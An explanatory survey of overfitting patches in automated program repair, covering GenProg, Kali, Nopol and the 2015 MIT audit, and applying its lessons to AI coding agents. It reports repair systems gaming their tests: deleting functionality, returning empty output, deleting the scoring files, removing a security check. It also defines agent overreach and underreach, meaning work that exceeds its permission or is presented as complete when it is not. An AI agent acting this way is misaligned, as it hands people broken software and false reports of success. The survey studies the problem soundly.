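# Overfitting patches in automated program repair, and what they predict for AI coding agents

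## What makes a patch plausible, correct or overfitting

Automated program repair uses software to generate patches, which are code changes meant to remove bugs. A bug is a fault in the code that makes a program behave differently from what its makers intended. Most repair systems judge a patch by running the program's tests, but a patch can pass every test and still be wrong. Researchers call such a patch overfitting. The same problem arises with coding agents, which are language models that read a code base, edit files and run commands over many steps, often guided by test results.

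### One bug and three patches

Suppose a bank's software contains this piece of code for withdrawals:

```
withdraw(balance, amount):
    if amount >= balance:
        refuse
    return balance - amount
```

The `if` line is a guard that rejects a withdrawal when the amount is greater than or equal to the balance. Otherwise, the program subtracts the amount and returns the new balance. With `>=`, a customer with 100 in the account cannot withdraw 100. The bank meant to let customers empty their accounts, so the guard should use `>`.

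A test is an input paired with the output the program should give, and a test suite is a collection of tests. The suite here has two tests. The first passes because `withdraw(100, 30)` returns 70, as it should. In the second, `withdraw(100, 100)` should return 0, but the program rejects the withdrawal, so the test fails.

Patch A deletes the guard, so the program always subtracts. Patch B keeps the faulty guard and adds a special case above it that returns 0 when the balance and the amount are both 100. Patch C changes `>=` to `>`. All three pass both tests, but they give different results on inputs that neither test covers.

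| Input | Intended | Unpatched | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (100, 30), tested | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| (100, 100), tested | 0 | refuses | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 50), untested | 0 | refuses | 0 | refuses | 0 |
| (100, 130), untested | refuse | refuses | −30 | refuses | refuses |

Patch A lets customers overdraw. Patch B helps only the customer who has exactly 100 and wants all of it.

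More tests would help, but no suite covers everything. *Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as a check on a finite set of cases chosen from a usually infinite domain. Each case also needs an expected output, and the source of that output is called the test oracle. The "Intended" column of the table is easy to fill in for a bank withdrawal but can be very hard for a compiler or a physics simulation. Barr, Harman and colleagues note in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* that without an automated oracle, a person has to judge whether the observed behaviour is right. In program repair, the oracle may be an expected value already written into a test, another version of the program, or a reviewer's opinion.

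### From tests to a patch

A repair system takes a faulty program and a correctness criterion, which in practice is nearly always a test suite (see the survey by Gao, Noller and Roychoudhury, 2022). The suite must include at least one failing test, which demonstrates the bug. The passing tests represent the behaviour the patch should preserve. The system outputs one or more patches that make all the tests pass, or nothing if it finds none.

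Most systems first rank the program's statements by how likely each is to contain the fault. One common score, Ochiai, divides the number of failing tests that run a statement by √(F × n), where F is the number of failing tests in the suite and n is the number of tests, passing or failing, that run the statement. In the withdrawal program, the guard runs in both tests and scores 1/√2, or about 0.71. The subtraction runs only in the passing test and scores 0. The "refuse" line runs only in the failing test and scores 1, the highest possible, although the mistake is in the line above it.

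Repair systems differ in how they arrive at a patch. Generate-and-validate repair produces many candidate patches, runs the tests on each, and keeps those that pass. The simplest version stops at the first success. GenProg, one of the earliest such systems, makes its candidates by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere in the same program. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) introduced Kali, a deliberately crude system built for comparison. Kali can only remove functionality, for example by replacing an "if" condition with a constant true or false. Patch A, which sets the withdrawal guard to false, is an edit of this kind. Such deletions made up most of the plausible patches from the early systems.

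Synthesis-based repair works in the opposite order, first deriving constraints from the tests and then solving them. *Nopol* (Xuan, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) describes a system of the same name that repairs faulty or missing "if" conditions in Java programs. It would repair the withdrawal guard as follows.

1. Run the failing test twice, once with the guard forced to true and once with it forced to false. Forced to false, the program returns 0 and the test passes, so the new guard must be false for (100, 100).
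2. Run the whole suite and record the variables at that point. In the passing test the guard was already false, so the new guard must be false for (100, 30) as well.
3. Give these requirements to a constraint solver, a program that searches for an expression meeting all of them. The expression may use the recorded variables, a few constants such as 0 and 1, comparisons, arithmetic, and logical operators.
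4. Translate the solution back into code and run the tests again.

The condition `balance < amount` meets both requirements and is equivalent to patch C. The condition `balance < 0` also meets both requirements, but it is never true of an account in credit, so it has the same effect as patch A. Nopol tries simpler expressions first, but both conditions are single comparisons, so this preference does not separate them. Neither the tests nor the constraints require a refusal. A third test, in which `withdraw(100, 130)` should refuse, would rule out `balance < 0`.

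The method can work well on real code. In the Apache Commons Math library, Nopol replaced the condition `u * v == 0` with a check on whether `u` or `v` is zero. The original condition can give the wrong result when the product is too large for the integer type.

A system can combine the two approaches. SPR, one of two systems examined in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016), generates candidates from templates such as "the old condition and P" and uses synthesis to find P. Under either approach, the system establishes only that its patch passes the tests.

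### The definitions

Let D be the set of valid inputs, and let T, a finite subset of D, be the inputs the tests cover. Let s(x) be the intended output for input x, and p(x) the output of the patched program. Assume the tests' expected outputs are right.

- A patch is **plausible** if p(x) = s(x) for every x in T.
- A patch is **correct** if p(x) = s(x) for every x in D.
- A patch is **overfitting** if it is plausible but not correct, so that p(x) ≠ s(x) for at least one x in D that lies outside T.

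In the example, D contains all pairs of whole numbers with a balance of at least 0 and an amount of at least 1. T contains (100, 30) and (100, 100). Patches A, B and C are all plausible, but only C is correct.

Some papers use "plausible" only for patches that pass the tests but are wrong. Long and Rinard define it by the tests alone, so every correct patch is also plausible. Under their definition, plausibility depends on both the patch and the test suite. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair*, an audit of how repair studies use tests. If `withdraw(100, 130)` is added to the suite, patch A is no longer plausible even though its code hasn't changed, but this doesn't affect whether the patch is correct, because correctness doesn't depend on the suite.

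This definition of correctness is hard to apply because s is rarely written down. For example, nobody has specified what `withdraw(100, -20)` should do. All three patches return 120, which turns a withdrawal into a deposit. This is a fault only if negative amounts belong to D. Long and Rinard acknowledge that whether a patch corrects a defect can be hard to determine and is sometimes not well defined, although they found no such case among the 69 defects they studied.

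Researchers often fall back on the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers made. It is good evidence of what the developers wanted, but a correct patch need not look like it. For example, the guard `balance - amount < 0` would be as correct as patch C. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 patches judged correct differed textually from the developers' version.

### Two ways to overfit

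*Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation* (Yu, Martinez and colleagues, 2018) splits D into the inputs that the unpatched program handles wrongly and those it handles correctly. A correct patch makes the program handle all of the first set correctly and breaks none of the second. An overfitting patch leaves some of the first set unfixed, breaks some of the second, or both.

*Incomplete fixing* means that the patch repairs some, but not all, of the inputs the program handled incorrectly. In the withdrawal program, these are the inputs where the amount equals the balance, and patch B repairs only one of them. *Regression introduction* means that the patch breaks inputs the program used to handle correctly. Patch A repairs every case where the amount equals the balance but breaks every case where the amount is larger. A patch can have both problems. With the guard `amount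 >= balance and balance != 100`, both tests would pass, but a customer with 50 still could not withdraw 50, and a customer with 100 could withdraw 130.

To see how common each fault is, Yu and colleagues ran Nopol on 224 real bugs from Defects4J, a collection drawn from open-source Java projects. Nopol found plausible patches for 42. The researchers then ran the patched programs on hundreds or thousands of newly generated tests per bug, using the developers' fixed version as the oracle. Twenty-six patches failed at least one new test: 13 were incomplete fixes and 19 introduced regressions, with 6 doing both. The other 16 passed all the new tests, but the researchers read them and judged only 2 correct. In total, 40 of the 42 patches were wrong, and the generated tests missed 14 of those. Reading patches can also lead to mistakes. An earlier study had called Nopol's patches for three of the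 bugs correct, and Yu and colleagues concluded that they were not.

The two faults also differ in how easily a tool can find them. Test-generation tools usually take the unpatched program's behaviour as the expected output. That program correctly refuses the input (100, 130), so a test recorded from it would expose patch A. It also refuses (50, 50), but that refusal is the bug, so a test recorded from that input would pass patch B and reject patch C.

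A patch can cause a regression by adding code as well as by deleting it. *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) describes a student's function for finding the median of three numbers, which failed when the third number was the median and the first was the largest. GenProg's patch added a rule: if the second number is smaller than the first, return the third. Only one of the six tests used for the repair had a second number smaller than the first, and in that test the third number was the median. The patched function passed all six. On a separate suite of seven tests, the original function passed six and the patched one passed five.

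Deleting code is not always harmful. One of the two Nopol patches that Yu and colleagues accepted as correct removes part of a condition, which is harmless because a function called later makes the same check.

### How far the comparison with machine learning goes

"Overfitting" comes from machine learning, where it describes a model that reproduces its training examples but makes errors on new ones. Smith and colleagues applied the term to program repair, treating the tests used to build a patch as training data and the tests kept back to judge it as held-out data. A test is visible if its content or results influence which patch a system produces or chooses. A plausible patch that fails a sound held-out test is overfitting, but one that passes them all may still be wrong on inputs they don't cover.

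The comparison holds in its main point, that a finite set of examples does not determine a function. *Automatic Programming* (2024), a paper on code generation, takes a single example, input 2 and output 4, and lists three programs that fit it: one doubles the input, one squares it, and one returns 4 when the input is 2. However many examples there are, code can always fit them by merely listing them, as patch B does.

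The comparison also holds when a tool can choose from a richer set of programs. In *Overfitting in Synthesis*, Padhi, Millstein and colleagues (2019) studied tools that propose an expression, receive a counterexample if it is wrong, and try again. On one problem, a tool needed 19 rounds when it could use only simple comparisons and 88 when it could use arbitrary integer arithmetic, because more of the expressions that fitted the examples were wrong. Across 180 problems, though, most slowdowns seemed to come from the size of the search rather than from overfitting. When a richer language slowed the tool down, the number of rounds stayed the same in 67% of cases and rose in 27%.

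The analogy with machine learning fails on how much error is acceptable. A learned model may be wrong occasionally, but Padhi and colleagues describe program synthesis as all-or-nothing, and so is the definition of a correct patch. If balances and amounts each range from 1 to 1,000, there are a million possible pairs. The unpatched withdrawal program is wrong on 1,000 of them, so by the usual measure of a classifier it is already 99.9% accurate. Patch B is wrong on 999 pairs and patch A on 499,500. Both count equally as overfitting, although a bank would be unlikely to consider them equally bad.

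Tests also make poor training data. Learning theory gives bounds on how many examples are enough, provided that they are drawn at random and a small error is tolerable. A standard bound for N candidate programs is (ln N + ln(1/δ))/ε examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that fits all of them has an error rate below ε. For 1,000 candidates, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, the bound is about 990 examples. *SynGuar* (2021), which starts from this theory, observes that synthesis tools may work from as few as two to four. Repair systems also have little evidence about the bug itself. Exactly one test failed for most of the defects that Qi and colleagues examined. Developers also choose their tests for a purpose rather than at random, so the bound does not strictly apply to a test suite of any size.

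Preferring simpler solutions, a common remedy for overfitting in machine learning, only partly works for patches. *Automatic Programming* suggests that favouring short code may lead to programs that generalise. This preference would count against patch B, but it would favour patch A, which leaves the shortest program. Smith and colleagues found that removing unnecessary edits from GenProg's patches made no significant difference to how many held-out tests the patched programs passed.

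A language model's training data may include the developers' fix for a bug. Wu and colleagues call this contamination and distinguish it from overfitting. If the model reproduces the right fix from memory, the patch is correct, but it is poor evidence that the model can repair unfamiliar code.

### Overreach and underreach

A coding agent usually works from a request in words as well as from tests, so its changes can also differ from what the person asked for. Overreach is changing more than the person asked for or allowed. Underreach is doing less than the person asked for while presenting the work as done. Patch A resembles overreach because a person who asks for customers to be able to empty their accounts hasn't given permission to remove the overdraft check. Patch B resembles underreach because it handles one customer's case but appears to fix the whole fault.

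## 2009 to 2015: the first repair systems and the discovery that their patches mostly delete code

GenProg was one of the first systems to repair bugs in large, real programs. In 2009 Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues presented it in *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* as a fully automated method that needs only the source code and a test suite, with no formal specification. By 2012 its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in open-source software. In 2015 a group at MIT checked those patches and the patches from two related systems. Most did not give the right output even on the tested inputs, and nearly all of the rest worked by removing code.

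### How GenProg searches for a patch

GenProg uses genetic programming, a search method loosely modelled on biological evolution. It keeps a population of candidate patches, scores them, and combines and alters the high scorers to make new ones. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, describes the version that the MIT group later examined, which works on C programs.

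1. Run the tests and record which statements each test executes. A statement that only failing tests execute gets a weight of 1.0. One that both failing and passing tests execute gets 0.1, and one that no test executes gets 0.
2. Create 40 candidate patches by making one random edit for each. To make an edit, pick a statement at random, using the weights as odds. Then, with equal probability, delete it, insert another statement before it, or replace it with another statement.
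3. Score each candidate by applying it, compiling the program, and running the failing tests together with a random tenth of the passing ones. Run the full suite only on the candidates with the top score.
4. Choose parents by tournament, in which the best-scoring member of a small random group goes through.
5. Cross the parents in pairs. A candidate is a list of edits, so crossover joins two lists end to end and drops each edit with a probability of one half. If one parent deletes statement 5 and the other inserts a copy of statement 12 before statement 8, their offspring may have both edits, one of them or neither. Then give every parent and offspring one further random edit.
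6. Repeat from step 3 until a candidate passes every test, or until ten generations or 12 hours have gone by. Stop at the first success. An optional last step strips out the edits that the tests do not need.

GenProg takes the statements it inserts only from the same program, on the theory that a program that handles something incorrectly in one place often handles it correctly elsewhere. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues give the example of nullhttpd, a small web server, in *GenProg*. The server didn't check the length that a client declared for the data in a POST request, so an attacker could declare a negative length and overwrite the server's memory. Another function in the same program did check the length. GenProg's five-line patch sent the data through that function, which removed the vulnerability and kept POST requests working.

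The choice of edits also limits what GenProg can repair. It moves whole statements and cannot change an expression inside one, so it could not turn `>=` into `>` in the bank's withdrawal program. It could produce patch C only if the right guard already existed elsewhere in the bank's code. But it can always delete a statement. Only the failing test executes the "refuse" line, so that line has the highest weight, and one in three edits to it is a deletion. After a deletion, the program does the subtraction whether or not the guard is true. Both tests pass, so GenProg stops, and the bank gets the same result as with patch A.

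### Why one failing test gives the search no direction

The score of a candidate P, called its fitness, is a weighted count of the tests it passes:

fitness(P) = w₁ × (previously passing tests that P passes) + w₂ × (previously failing tests that P passes)

In the study of 105 defects, w₁ was 1 and w₂ was 2. A search like this works well only if partial progress raises the score, but most of the defects had only one failing test. Suppose a program has 100 passing tests and one failing test. It scores 100 unpatched and 102 with a patch that passes every test. An edit that makes half of the right fix will usually leave the failing test failing, so it scores at most 100, the same as no edit. A candidate can score 101 only by passing the failing test and breaking one of the others.

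Ding (2020), in *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair*, compares the result to a landscape with large, flat plateaus. Ding suggests this may be because a test either passes or fails, with no credit for output that is partly right.

The weights can even favour destructive edits. In the *GenProg* paper's experiments, w₂ was 10 and each program typically had two to six passing tests. With six passing tests, a candidate that passes the originally failing test but fails the other six scores 10, while the unpatched program scores 6. GenProg would not accept that candidate as a repair, but it would favour it over the unpatched program when selecting parents for new candidates.

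Two later systems kept GenProg's basic edits and changed the search. RSRepair replaces the genetic search with a random one. AE works through all single-edit patches, skipping those that its analysis finds equivalent to others. RSRepair's developers reported that it found patches faster than GenProg and with fewer attempts, as one would expect if the fitness score gave the search little guidance.

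### The reported successes

GenProg's developers reported that it repaired 55 of 105 defects. AE's developers reported repairs for 54 of the same 105, and RSRepair's reported repairs for all 24 defects they tried, which were taken from GenProg's 55. The 105 defects came from eight C programs, including the php and python interpreters, the image library libtiff and the compression tool gzip. Together the programs had 5.1 million lines of code and 10,193 tests. A successful GenProg repair cost an average of $7.32 in rented computing time. The GenProg work won a bronze award from the evolutionary computing community in 2012 (SIGEVO, *Bronze Award, 2012 Humies, Scalable Human-Competitive Software Repair*, 2014).

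"Repaired" here meant that a patch had passed the tests, which is how Le Goues and colleagues defined a repair in the *GenProg* paper. In the larger study, the team let the search continue past the first success and obtained 318 distinct patches. They compared two repairs in detail with the developers' own fixes and left a study of patch quality to future work.

The team had also gathered the defects automatically, by searching each program's history for pairs of versions in which the later one passed tests that the earlier one failed. Such a pair usually marks a bug fix, but it can also arise when developers deliberately change what the program does and update the tests to match. Qi and colleagues, the MIT group, went through the commit logs and concluded that 36 of the 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes of this sort. That leaves 69, the number that Long and Rinard studied.

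### Repairs that met the letter of the test

Researchers who worked with these systems had stories about patches that passed tests for the wrong reason. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from across evolutionary computing. Its co-authors include two of GenProg's developers, Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer.

In one story, MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg changed the program so that it always returned an empty list, which counted as sorted because it had no numbers out of order.

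In another experiment, a candidate's score depended on how closely its output matched a set of target files. After several generations, many candidates had perfect scores although they were plainly broken. One of them had deleted the target files when it ran. With nothing left to compare, the scoring code gave full marks to that candidate and all the others. In a third case, researchers capped the processor time that a candidate could use, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used no processor time.

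The sorting tests did not check whether the output contained the same numbers as the input. The target files failed as a check because the program under test could alter them. Lehman and colleagues report that in every case the researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the fitness function or forbidding the behaviour. They selected their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions because they were striking, so the collection is weak evidence of how often repairs go wrong in this way. The MIT audit could measure that frequency because it covered all the patches that a system had produced for a fixed set of defects.

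### The 2015 audit

The developers of all three systems had published their patches, and GenProg's developers had also published their testing code. Qi and colleagues released their first results in February 2015. They applied each patch, recompiled the program, ran it on the tested inputs and compared the output with the right output. They then analysed every patch that gave the right output to see whether it was correct. They covered all the reported patches for GenProg and AE, and the first five for each defect for RSRepair.

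| | GenProg | RSRepair | AE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects attempted | 105 | 24 | 105 |
| Defects reported as repaired | 55 | 24 | 54 |
| Defects with a plausible patch | 18 | 10 | 27 |
| Defects with a correct patch | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Patches examined | 414 | 120 | 54 |
| Plausible patches | 110 | 44 | 27 |
| Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion | 104 | 37 | 22 |
| Correct patches | 5 | 4 | 3 |

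### Acceptance checks weaker than the intended test

For 37 of GenProg's 55 defects, none of the reported patches was plausible. This should not have been possible, because GenProg stops only when a candidate passes every test. The scripts that ran the tests and reported the results were faulty. Many of them checked only the exit code, a number that a program returns to the operating system when it ends, with 0 conventionally meaning success. Qi and colleagues call this kind of check a weak proxy, because the exit code may not reflect whether the output is correct.

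For libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only the exit code, so a patched tool could write a wrong image and still pass if it exited normally. Of the 155 patches GenProg produced for libtiff, 137 were implausible. Libtiff's own developers appear to have written the scripts to test changes made by people.

The problem with php was harder to spot. The script that runs php's tests is itself a php program, and GenProg's testing code ran it on the patched interpreter, so a bad patch could affect the script as well as the tests. It could make the script end with exit code 0 even though a test had failed. It could also crash the interpreter, in which case the testing code discarded the part of the exit status that recorded the crash and read the rest as 0. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 28 php defects, but only 5 of those had a plausible patch.

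Together, libtiff and php accounted for 45 of the 55 reported repairs, so the faulty test scripts for those two programs caused most of the overcount. RSRepair used the same testing code, and AE's patches showed the same pattern.

### What the correct patches did

The scripts explain why so few patches were plausible, but not why so few of the plausible ones were correct. GenProg and RSRepair had correct patches for the same two defects, and AE had correct patches for those two and one more. For every patch they judged wrong, Qi and colleagues had a test that exposed the fault. When they had to write a new test, the developers' version of the program passed it.

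For both defects that all three systems repaired, the right patch was a deletion. One was a deliberate change rather than a bug. Python's developers had decided to drop support for two-digit years, which mainly meant removing the 17 lines that handled them. The other, in php, required removing an obsolete check. AE's third success was the only one that added code. It fixed a fault in how php splits up web addresses by copying an existing `if` statement to a second place.

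### Patches that delete the feature

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting one statement or block, or adding a `return` or `exit` that skipped the code after it. The same was true of 37 of RSRepair's 44 plausible patches and 22 of AE's 27. This was not always obvious from the text of a patch, which could be complicated.

In a longer version of the audit, Qi and colleagues also examined patches from GenProg's first two papers, both from 2009. One of them is for `look`, a Unix tool that searches a sorted dictionary file for lines that begin with given letters. It does this by binary search, which repeatedly halves the part of the file still to be searched. On an unsorted file the search never ended. The patch amounts to this change:

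```
- mid = (top + bot) / 2;
+ exit(0);
```

The deleted line finds the midpoint for the next step of the search. With the patch, `look` exits when it reaches that point and prints nothing, whatever the user is looking for. This removes the endless loop but also the tool's only function. The patch passed because the correct output for every test was empty. A test that looked up a word in the dictionary would have made the patch implausible, but the test script would still have accepted it because it checked only the exit code.

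Nine of the 11 patches from those two papers were wrong, and the two correct ones fixed sample programs of under 30 lines. The patch for nullhttpd made the server answer every POST request with an error message. It differs from the five-line patch in the *GenProg* paper because GenProg searches randomly, so different runs can produce patches of very different quality for the same bug.

That may also explain a disagreement over three other programs. In the *GenProg* paper, Le Goues and colleagues inspected the patches for uniq, deroff and flex and judged that they removed faulty code without harming untested behaviour. Qi and colleagues found that the patched uniq, which filters out repeated lines, treated every input file as empty. The patched deroff, which strips formatting codes from text, discarded text it should have kept, and the patched flex rejected valid input. Unless the two teams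 examined patches from different runs, the inspection missed failures that a few ordinary inputs would have shown.

The most serious case among the 105 defects was in libtiff. The library had a check against integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for its type and wraps round to a wrong value. A coding mistake made the check reject valid values. One test triggered the mistake, but no test required the check to catch a real overflow. The generated patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole from an earlier version of libtiff (CVE-2006-2025) that a remote attacker could use to run code on the victim's machine.

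Other deletions were easier to notice. The patched gzip could not decompress ordinary files, and the patched php could not store whole numbers in one of its basic data structures. Some deletions did little harm. Two patches removed code that released memory, so the program would slowly use up memory but no longer crash. Human programmers sometimes do the same when a memory fault is hard to track down.

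In most of these cases, only the failing test used the feature, so removing the feature stops that test from failing and affects no other test. Qi and colleagues point out that such a suite can still be good enough for human developers, who know what the feature is for and want to keep it. An earlier study had found that people could maintain code with GenProg's patches as accurately as code with human patches, and with less effort. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is less surprising given that most of the patches only remove code.

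### Stronger tests led to no patches

Weak tests were not the whole problem, because better tests did not lead GenProg to correct patches. Qi and colleagues corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the wrong patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced an incorrect patch, with the same random seeds. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two defects, one in libtiff and one in the web server lighttpd. All 13 were plausible but wrong. When the researchers added a test for each of the two defects and ran GenProg again, it found no patches.

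The stronger tests helped, because having no patch is better than having one that reopens a security hole, but they did not turn any wrong patch into a correct one. Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations.

One explanation is that GenProg could not build the correct patch. The search space of SPR, a system with a richer set of edits, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and only 3 of those patches are also in GenProg's search space. The audit also cites a study of more than 7,000 changes by human programmers, which found that only 3% to 17% of them could have been built entirely from lines already in the program.

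The other explanation is that the search space contained correct patches but the search did not find them. With one failing test, the fitness score gives almost no information about which candidates are getting closer to a fix, so the genetic search becomes nearly random.

Later work on Java programs gives some support to the second explanation. *ARJA* (Yuan and Banzhaf, 2017) also reuses only existing code, but its search can recombine parts of an edit as well as whole edits. On 224 real bugs, it found plausible patches for 59 and correct ones for at least 18, compared with 27 and 5 for a Java version of GenProg. So a better search can find more correct patches without using new kinds of code. Even so, about two thirds of the bugs for which ARJA found plausible patches had no patch confirmed as correct.

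Ding had less success with a search that favoured candidates whose internal behaviour differed from that of the rest, which was meant to tell apart patches with equal test scores. On four small student programs, 13 of the system's 26 patches passed an independent set of tests, compared with 12 of 25 for GenProg. For most of the bugs, either nearly all of the patches passed or nearly all failed, regardless of which system produced them. Four bugs are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that the tests given to a repair system can matter more than how it searches.

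### Kali, a system that can only delete

The audit raised the question of how much GenProg's machinery was contributing. To find out, Qi and colleagues compared it with Kali, which has three kinds of edit:

- replace the condition of an `if` statement with true or false, so that the same branch always runs;
- insert a `return` at some point in a function, so that the rest is skipped;
- remove a statement or block.

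Kali ranks statements much as GenProg does, but by a fixed rule. It puts statements that more failing tests execute first. It breaks ties in favor of the statement that fewer passing tests execute, and any remaining ties in favor of the one that runs later in the failing tests. Kali takes the top 500 statements and tries every change to a condition, then every inserted `return`, then every removal. It makes no random choices and computes no scores, and the complete list had at most 1,700 patches for every defect that Kali could patch. On the withdrawal program, which has a single `if`, Kali would reach patch A in at most two attempts.

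On the 105 defects, Kali found plausible patches for 27 and correct ones for 3. AE had the same totals, while GenProg found plausible patches for 18 and correct ones for 2. Kali usually needed only tens of minutes. It also searched the whole program, whereas GenProg needed a developer to name the file to patch.

The comparison was not quite even, because Kali ran with the corrected scripts and the other systems had run with the faulty ones. Those systems may have stopped at an implausible patch before reaching a plausible one. The reruns largely remove this doubt for GenProg, because they included the 37 defects for which it had only implausible patches, and with working scripts it found no patch for any of them. Nobody reran RSRepair or AE in the same way.

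Kali's results show that, by the audit's count, a system that only removes functionality could do at least as well on this benchmark as GenProg or AE. A count of plausible patches therefore cannot show that a system does anything more than delete code. There were also too few correct patches for the difference between 3 and 2 to be meaningful. Deletion is still not a good way to repair programs, since 24 of Kali's 27 plausible patches were wrong, and Qi and colleagues do not recommend Kali or the other three systems as a source of correct patches. The result also depends on the test suites, and Qi and colleagues expect that deletion would succeed less often if the tests covered the faulty features more fully.

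Kali's wrong patches can still help a developer find a bug. In 13 of the 24 cases, Kali changed the same line as the developers' fix. When removing a line makes a failing test pass, the line is probably involved in the fault, even if the program needs it.

### How GenProg's developers responded

Weimer, one of GenProg's developers, commented on a draft of the MIT group's audit, and the benchmark's maintainers were already working on the faulty scripts. By the time the paper went to the conference, they had fixed the crash problem in php, but the libtiff scripts still checked only exit codes.

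Le Goues and colleagues had also defended some deletions in print three years before the audit. One patch in the *GenProg* paper, for a security hole in php's text replacement, disables the replacement of single characters and leaves the text unchanged. They argued that disabling a function to stop an attack is often legitimate, and compared it to running a system in a safe mode, but acknowledged that it could do harm in other settings.

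In 2019 GenProg's creators gave a talk about their decade of work on repair, titled *It Does What You Say, Not What You Mean*. Their fullest later statement on patch quality is a retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which does not dispute or discuss the audit's figures. They accept that tests are only a partial specification, and they regard GenProg mainly as proof that a machine could produce useful patches for real programs.

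They do object to treating the developers' fix as the only standard. A GenProg patch for openldap, a directory server, removed a faulty loop that handled large tag numbers. The patched server can handle only 127 tags, but openldap defines about 30, so the patch makes no difference in practice. By the strict definition, the patch is correct only if requests with undefined tags are not valid inputs.

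The retrospective also returns to the php patch, which GenProg's developers had tested on a web server with 12,000 past php requests. The share of requests with different results was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They conclude that deleting a rarely used feature may be acceptable when a vulnerability is severe and no one is available to fix it properly. They also say they first imagined GenProg's patches as suggestions for a programmer to review, where a wrong patch does less harm. They cite a 2024 study in which overfitting suggestions made people less likely to debug a program successfully, though this harm was smaller than the benefit of correct suggestions.

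These arguments are somewhat persuasive for openldap and php, where the developers had looked into how people use the software. GenProg has no such information, so it would have accepted the patches even if every user had relied on the deleted feature, as every user of `look` does.

Past requests are also a poor guide when the deleted code is a security check. A slide from a talk by Weimer (2013) reads: "Only attackers and bugs care about unspecified, untested behavior." The overflow check in libtiff was untested behaviour. Replaying ordinary image files would not have shown that the check was missing, because it matters only when someone sends a malicious file.

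## 2015 to 2024: measuring overfitting with tests the repair system never saw

The MIT group's audit depended on experts who read each patch and wrote new tests to expose the wrong ones. In the same year, Smith and colleagues published a study that used only tests. They gave the repair system one test suite for a program and ran the finished patch on a second, independent suite. This let them check thousands of patches in the same way and change one condition at a time. Other researchers then applied the approach to different repair systems and larger programs.

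### 998 buggy homework programs

The method works best on programs small enough to have two thorough test suites. Smith and colleagues took their programs from an introductory C course with about 200 students at the University of California, Davis. The six assignments included finding the median of three numbers, finding the smallest of four, and counting syllables. The instructor's solutions were 13 to 24 lines long. Students could submit as often as they liked before the deadline, and a grading program showed them how many tests they had passed but not the tests themselves. Their submissions included 998 different buggy versions, which the researchers published as a dataset called IntroClass.

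Each assignment has two suites of six to ten tests. The instructor wrote one from the assignment's requirements, grouping inputs that a program should handle the same way and taking one input from each group. The researchers made the other with KLEE, a tool that analyses a program's code to find inputs that reach each branch. They ran KLEE on the instructor's solution and added tests by hand for any branches it missed.

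The main experiment used the 778 versions that passed some of the instructor's tests and failed others. GenProg and RSRepair (which the paper calls by its earlier name, TrpAutoRepair) tried to repair each version using the instructor's whole suite and random samples of a quarter, a half and three quarters of it. Each tool made 20 attempts per version in each of these four settings, for a total of 62,240 attempts per tool. GenProg found a plausible patch for 466 of the versions and RSRepair for 444.

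The researchers then ran the patched programs on the KLEE tests. The median patch passed 75% of them for both GenProg and RSRepair, and the means were 68.7% and 72.1%. AE, which produces only one patch per program, did worse, with a median of 50% and a mean of 64.2%. These percentages measure how many held-out tests a typical patch passes. The share of patches that are correct would be lower if most patches fail at least one test.

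### Why repair could make a good program worse

A patched program can fail a held-out test because the patch broke something or because the program was already faulty. To tell these apart, Smith and colleagues ran the held-out tests on each program before and after the repair. They concluded that both tools tended to do more harm than good to programs that already passed most of their tests.

The evidence for this is clearer for RSRepair, whose patches did worse the better the original program was. GenProg's patches, by contrast, tended to do slightly better on better programs. Its trend line shows net harm to programs that had passed fewer than 75% of the tests used for the repair, and roughly no net effect above that. So GenProg rarely improved a good program by much.

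Part of the explanation is that a program that passes seven of eight held-out tests can gain only one but lose seven. The tools also make coarse edits, deleting or copying whole statements, and a suite of six to nine tests checks little of the behaviour around the edit. GenProg's patch for the median program, described earlier, passed the one held-out test that the student's version had failed, but failed two that the student's version had passed.

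### The source of the tests mattered more than their number

Larger samples of the instructor's suite led to patches that passed more held-out tests. The trend was statistically significant for both tools but explained little of the variation between patches.

Who wrote the tests made a bigger difference. Patches from both tools did much worse when the researchers swapped the suites, using the KLEE tests for repair and the instructor's for evaluation. The median assignment shows how this can happen. Three different numbers can come in six orders, and the instructor's suite tests all six. The KLEE suite tests only three, and its other three tests use inputs with a repeated number. Both tests that GenProg's patch broke use an order missing from the KLEE suite. KLEE had picked inputs to reach every branch of the instructor's solution, but a student's program may go wrong in places where that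 solution has no branch.

### Smaller patches, voting and novice programmers

GenProg's developers had suggested that small patches were less likely to contain special cases for the tests. However, removing unnecessary edits made no significant difference. RSRepair makes only one edit per patch, but its median patch passed the same share of held-out tests as GenProg's.

When a tool had found at least three patches for a bug, Smith and colleagues also tried voting, running all the patched versions on each input and taking the most common output. With GenProg, voting did not do significantly better than a single patch. With RSRepair, it helped only when the KLEE tests had guided the repair, and then negligibly. The patches for a given bug were too similar for their errors to cancel out.

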